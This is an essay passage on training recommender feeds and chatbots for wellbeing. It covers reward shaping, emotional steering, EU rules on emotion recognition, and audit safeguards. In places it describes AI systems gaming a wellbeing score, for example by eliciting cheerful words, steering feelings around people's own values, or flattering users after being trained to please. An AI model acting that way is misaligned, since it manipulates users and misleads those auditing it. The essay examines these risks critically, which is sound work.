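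*Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, Stray's shorter account for Partnership on AI, concedes that optimizing survey answers alone would probably fail in predictable ways. Its main argument is that companies are already optimizing something, so refusing to measure wellbeing leaves them optimizing engagement. This is a good argument for measuring wellbeing but a weaker one for training on those measurements, since a company could also respond by optimizing less.

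Anderson and colleagues make the most specific proposal for chatbots. They want every provider to offer at least one opt-in mode that it trains and evaluates for long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The provider would ask volunteers follow-up questions days or weeks later. It would use their answers first for evaluation, and for training only once it had shown they were valid.

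Training could use three kinds of signal, which differ greatly in cost:

- The cheapest signal scores single replies for habits that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping people to live with uncertainty or see another person's point of view.
- A more expensive one uses a model that predicts, partway through a conversation, how things will eventually turn out.
- The most expensive one compares whole conversations by what people later say about them.

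The predictive model could help work out which reply deserves the credit. In a technique called potential-based shaping, the chatbot earns a bonus equal to the change in the prediction after each reply. Suppose the predicted outcome goes from 5 to 6 to 5.5, and designers set it to 0 when the conversation ends. The bonuses are +1, −0.5 and −5.5. They add up to −5, and would do so whatever happened in between, so the chatbot earns no extra bonus by making someone miserable and then cheering them up. The bonuses speed up learning, but the final ranking of possible behaviours depends only on the real outcome. This guarantee requires the company to keep collecting real outcomes. If it stopped and rewarded the chatbot for the predicted outcome instead, the prediction would become an ordinary proxy.

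Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups are noisy and could become intrusive, but reply that companies already train on engagement without checking its long-term effects. They also argue that better settings and reminders wouldn't be enough, because a model trained to please would keep working against them. Their paper argues for building the mode but doesn't test one. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes a related experiment in which outside researchers and Meta employees changed Facebook's feed ranking for volunteers so that it responded to their feedback over several months.

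### Can steering feelings wrong people who end up happier?

Even if the network overcame all of this and could reliably raise Maria's wellbeing, some critics would still object. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) describes "affective self-alienation", in which a person's emotional responses gradually come to reflect a system's influence instead of her own history and values. Emotions also direct attention. If a feed slowly leads Maria to find local politics tedious and puppies delightful, she will notice politics less. She may never realize that she has stopped caring about it, and could sincerely report that she is content.

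This concern doesn't depend on the software misreading anyone. The objection can be put as follows.

1. People have an interest in their feelings being responses to their own lives and values.
2. A system that does whatever raises a wellbeing score will change their feelings by any means that work, including means that bypass their lives and values.

Conclusion: the system can wrong people even if the score is accurate and they end up happier.

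For example, after a quarrel the network could encourage Maria to ring her sister, or distract her with a funny video whenever she thinks about the quarrel. Even if both cheered her up equally, only the phone call would deal with what upset her. Cosmos Institute's *The Model and the Tree* makes the stronger claim that nobody can optimize another person's flourishing from outside, because flourishing requires people to be the authors of their own lives.

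One reply is that everything influences feelings, including friends, newspapers and a chronological feed. Kanwal and Tran argue that no design is neutral, and they point out that schools and public health campaigns deliberately shape what people want. This answers the demand that a feed have no emotional influence at all, but not the objection to how a feed influences people, because a teacher or a health campaign usually gives reasons that people can dispute, and a ranking algorithm doesn't.

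A better reply is that people can consent to being steered. Playing Maria the cheerful playlist she chose doesn't wrong her. If she asks her feed to help her stop brooding at night, its steering serves her own goal. Anderson and colleagues also propose that the chatbot briefly explain why it is challenging her and let her overrule it or switch modes at any time.

But consent given at the start may not cover changes she couldn't foresee, and the feed may have helped produce any consent she gives later. Ifländer and colleagues also doubt that disclosure protects people much, since knowing about an emotional influence doesn't stop it. The network could reduce these problems by recording what she wanted when she joined, letting her permission expire, and asking her to renew it after a week with the steering switched off. These steps still wouldn't get consent from her sister, or from friends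 whose sad posts lose their audience.

Control over the feed matters for a similar reason. If Maria could turn off the steering only by leaving the network where all her friends are, her agreement would mean little. The objection therefore counts heavily against tuning everyone's mood by default without telling them, but much less against a tool that people choose for a stated purpose and can easily stop using.

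### What the EU's emotion-recognition rules cover

The European Union's AI Act regulates emotion recognition, but not the kind that Maria's network would most likely use. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.

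The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban on emotion recognition applies in workplaces and schools mainly because employers and schools have so much power over workers and students. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the medical exception doesn't cover general wellbeing monitoring, such as detecting stress or burnout, so an employer can't justify a mood-reading camera by saying it's for staff wellbeing.

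Outside work and education, EU law generally allows biometric emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. For example, the ban doesn't cover a call centre that tracks customers' emotions through their voices, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*. The duties for these high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed many of them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For stand-alone systems, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to Horiuchi's *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026).

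The Commission interprets the ban as excluding emotion inferred from written text. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) cites the draft guidelines' example of software that analyses a text's sentiment to set the tone of an article. Horiuchi notes that the ban's wording doesn't mention biometric data and that the guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the ban more broadly. The definition of an emotion recognition system does mention biometric data, so the high-risk category for such systems also excludes text.

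A system's purpose also matters. Merely detecting a smile isn't emotion recognition, so a camera app that waits until everyone smiles isn't covered. The same detector would be covered if a company used it to estimate its users' happiness.

Maria's network could therefore score the words in her posts without triggering the Act's rules on emotion recognition, although other parts of the Act might apply. Data protection law would also apply. Horiuchi explains that a score about an identifiable person can count as personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and that it may get stronger protection if it reveals a health condition, such as depression.

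The evidence gives little reason to treat text so differently. The Act's preamble cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition, and *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) criticizes the Act for making the term a legal category anyway. Counts of emotion words in people's posts have also had almost no relationship with how the writers felt. Horiuchi proposes rules that would apply whenever technology attributes a mental state to an identifiable person, regardless of the data used and even if the company calls the result "engagement". The strictest duties would depend on the consequences, such as losing a job. Small changes in the order of content would not count as prohibited interventions.

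### Safeguards

Inferred emotion is safest to use as a warning sign. If scores fall among people who use a new feature, the network can survey them, and its staff can decide what to do. It shouldn't automatically show them more cheerful posts, because that could raise the scores without solving the problem. The network should also investigate sudden rises, since the system may be eliciting cheerful words, and it has to count how many people have stopped posting.

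A constraint goes further. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, design one for software that suggests places to visit. One version allows a suggestion only if the visit is likely enough to be worth the trip. Another allows it only if the user would expect little regret compared with the best alternative. If nothing qualifies, the software suggests nothing. They designed it for testing on simulated travellers, but suggesting nothing would also suit a feed. If no remaining post were likely enough to be worth Maria's time, the network could tell her that she had seen everything worth seeing. The constraint would still depend on predictions, and some posts would pass only because the network overestimated them.

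Surveys can check those predictions only if the company keeps some survey answers out of training. It could survey two separate random samples, using one to train its models and reserving the other for audits. Even then, the audit becomes a target as well if engineers test hundreds of changes and keep those with the best audit results, or if their bonuses depend on those results. An outside body should therefore run the audit, report only occasionally and change some of the questions over time.

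Long-running comparison groups can reveal effects that build up slowly. Suppose a network with 100 million users keeps a random 1% of them on an older version of the feed for a year. If only 2% of that million answer a life-satisfaction survey, the network has 20,000 answers, which is enough to detect an effect of 0.03 SD if at least as many other users answer. The older version has to stay fixed, because the comparison becomes less clear if its algorithm keeps learning from data that the new feed produces.

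Friends also influence one another, so people in the comparison group may feel the effects of a feed they don't have. Comparing users with non-users avoids some of this. Stray describes a standard from the engineering body IEEE that in effect recommends measuring both groups before and after a change. If users' life satisfaction falls from 6.8 to 6.7 while non-users' falls from 7.0 to 6.8, the estimated effect of the change is −0.1 − (−0.2) = +0.1. This estimate assumes the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful because people choose whether to join. In 2020, Stray knew of no published example of this method.

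Finally, a company can limit how hard it optimizes. It could increase the weight on a wellbeing score in small steps and stop when the audit survey results no longer improve, even if the score is still rising. It could also choose at random among the better options instead of always taking the best one, as the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. If the network picks at random from the top 10% of posts, each post is at most ten times as likely to appear as it would be in a random pick from all posts. So if one post in 10,000 would seriously harm Maria, her risk from each choice is at most one in 1,000, even if the score ranks every harmful post in the top 10%.

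That limit applies to each choice separately, and a feed makes many choices, so if Maria sees 100 posts a day, she could still see a harmful one every ten days. The limit also depends on the network choosing among posts that already exist. A chatbot would need a similarly safe set of replies to choose from, but if its designers had trained it to please people, many of the ordinary replies in that set would already be flattering.
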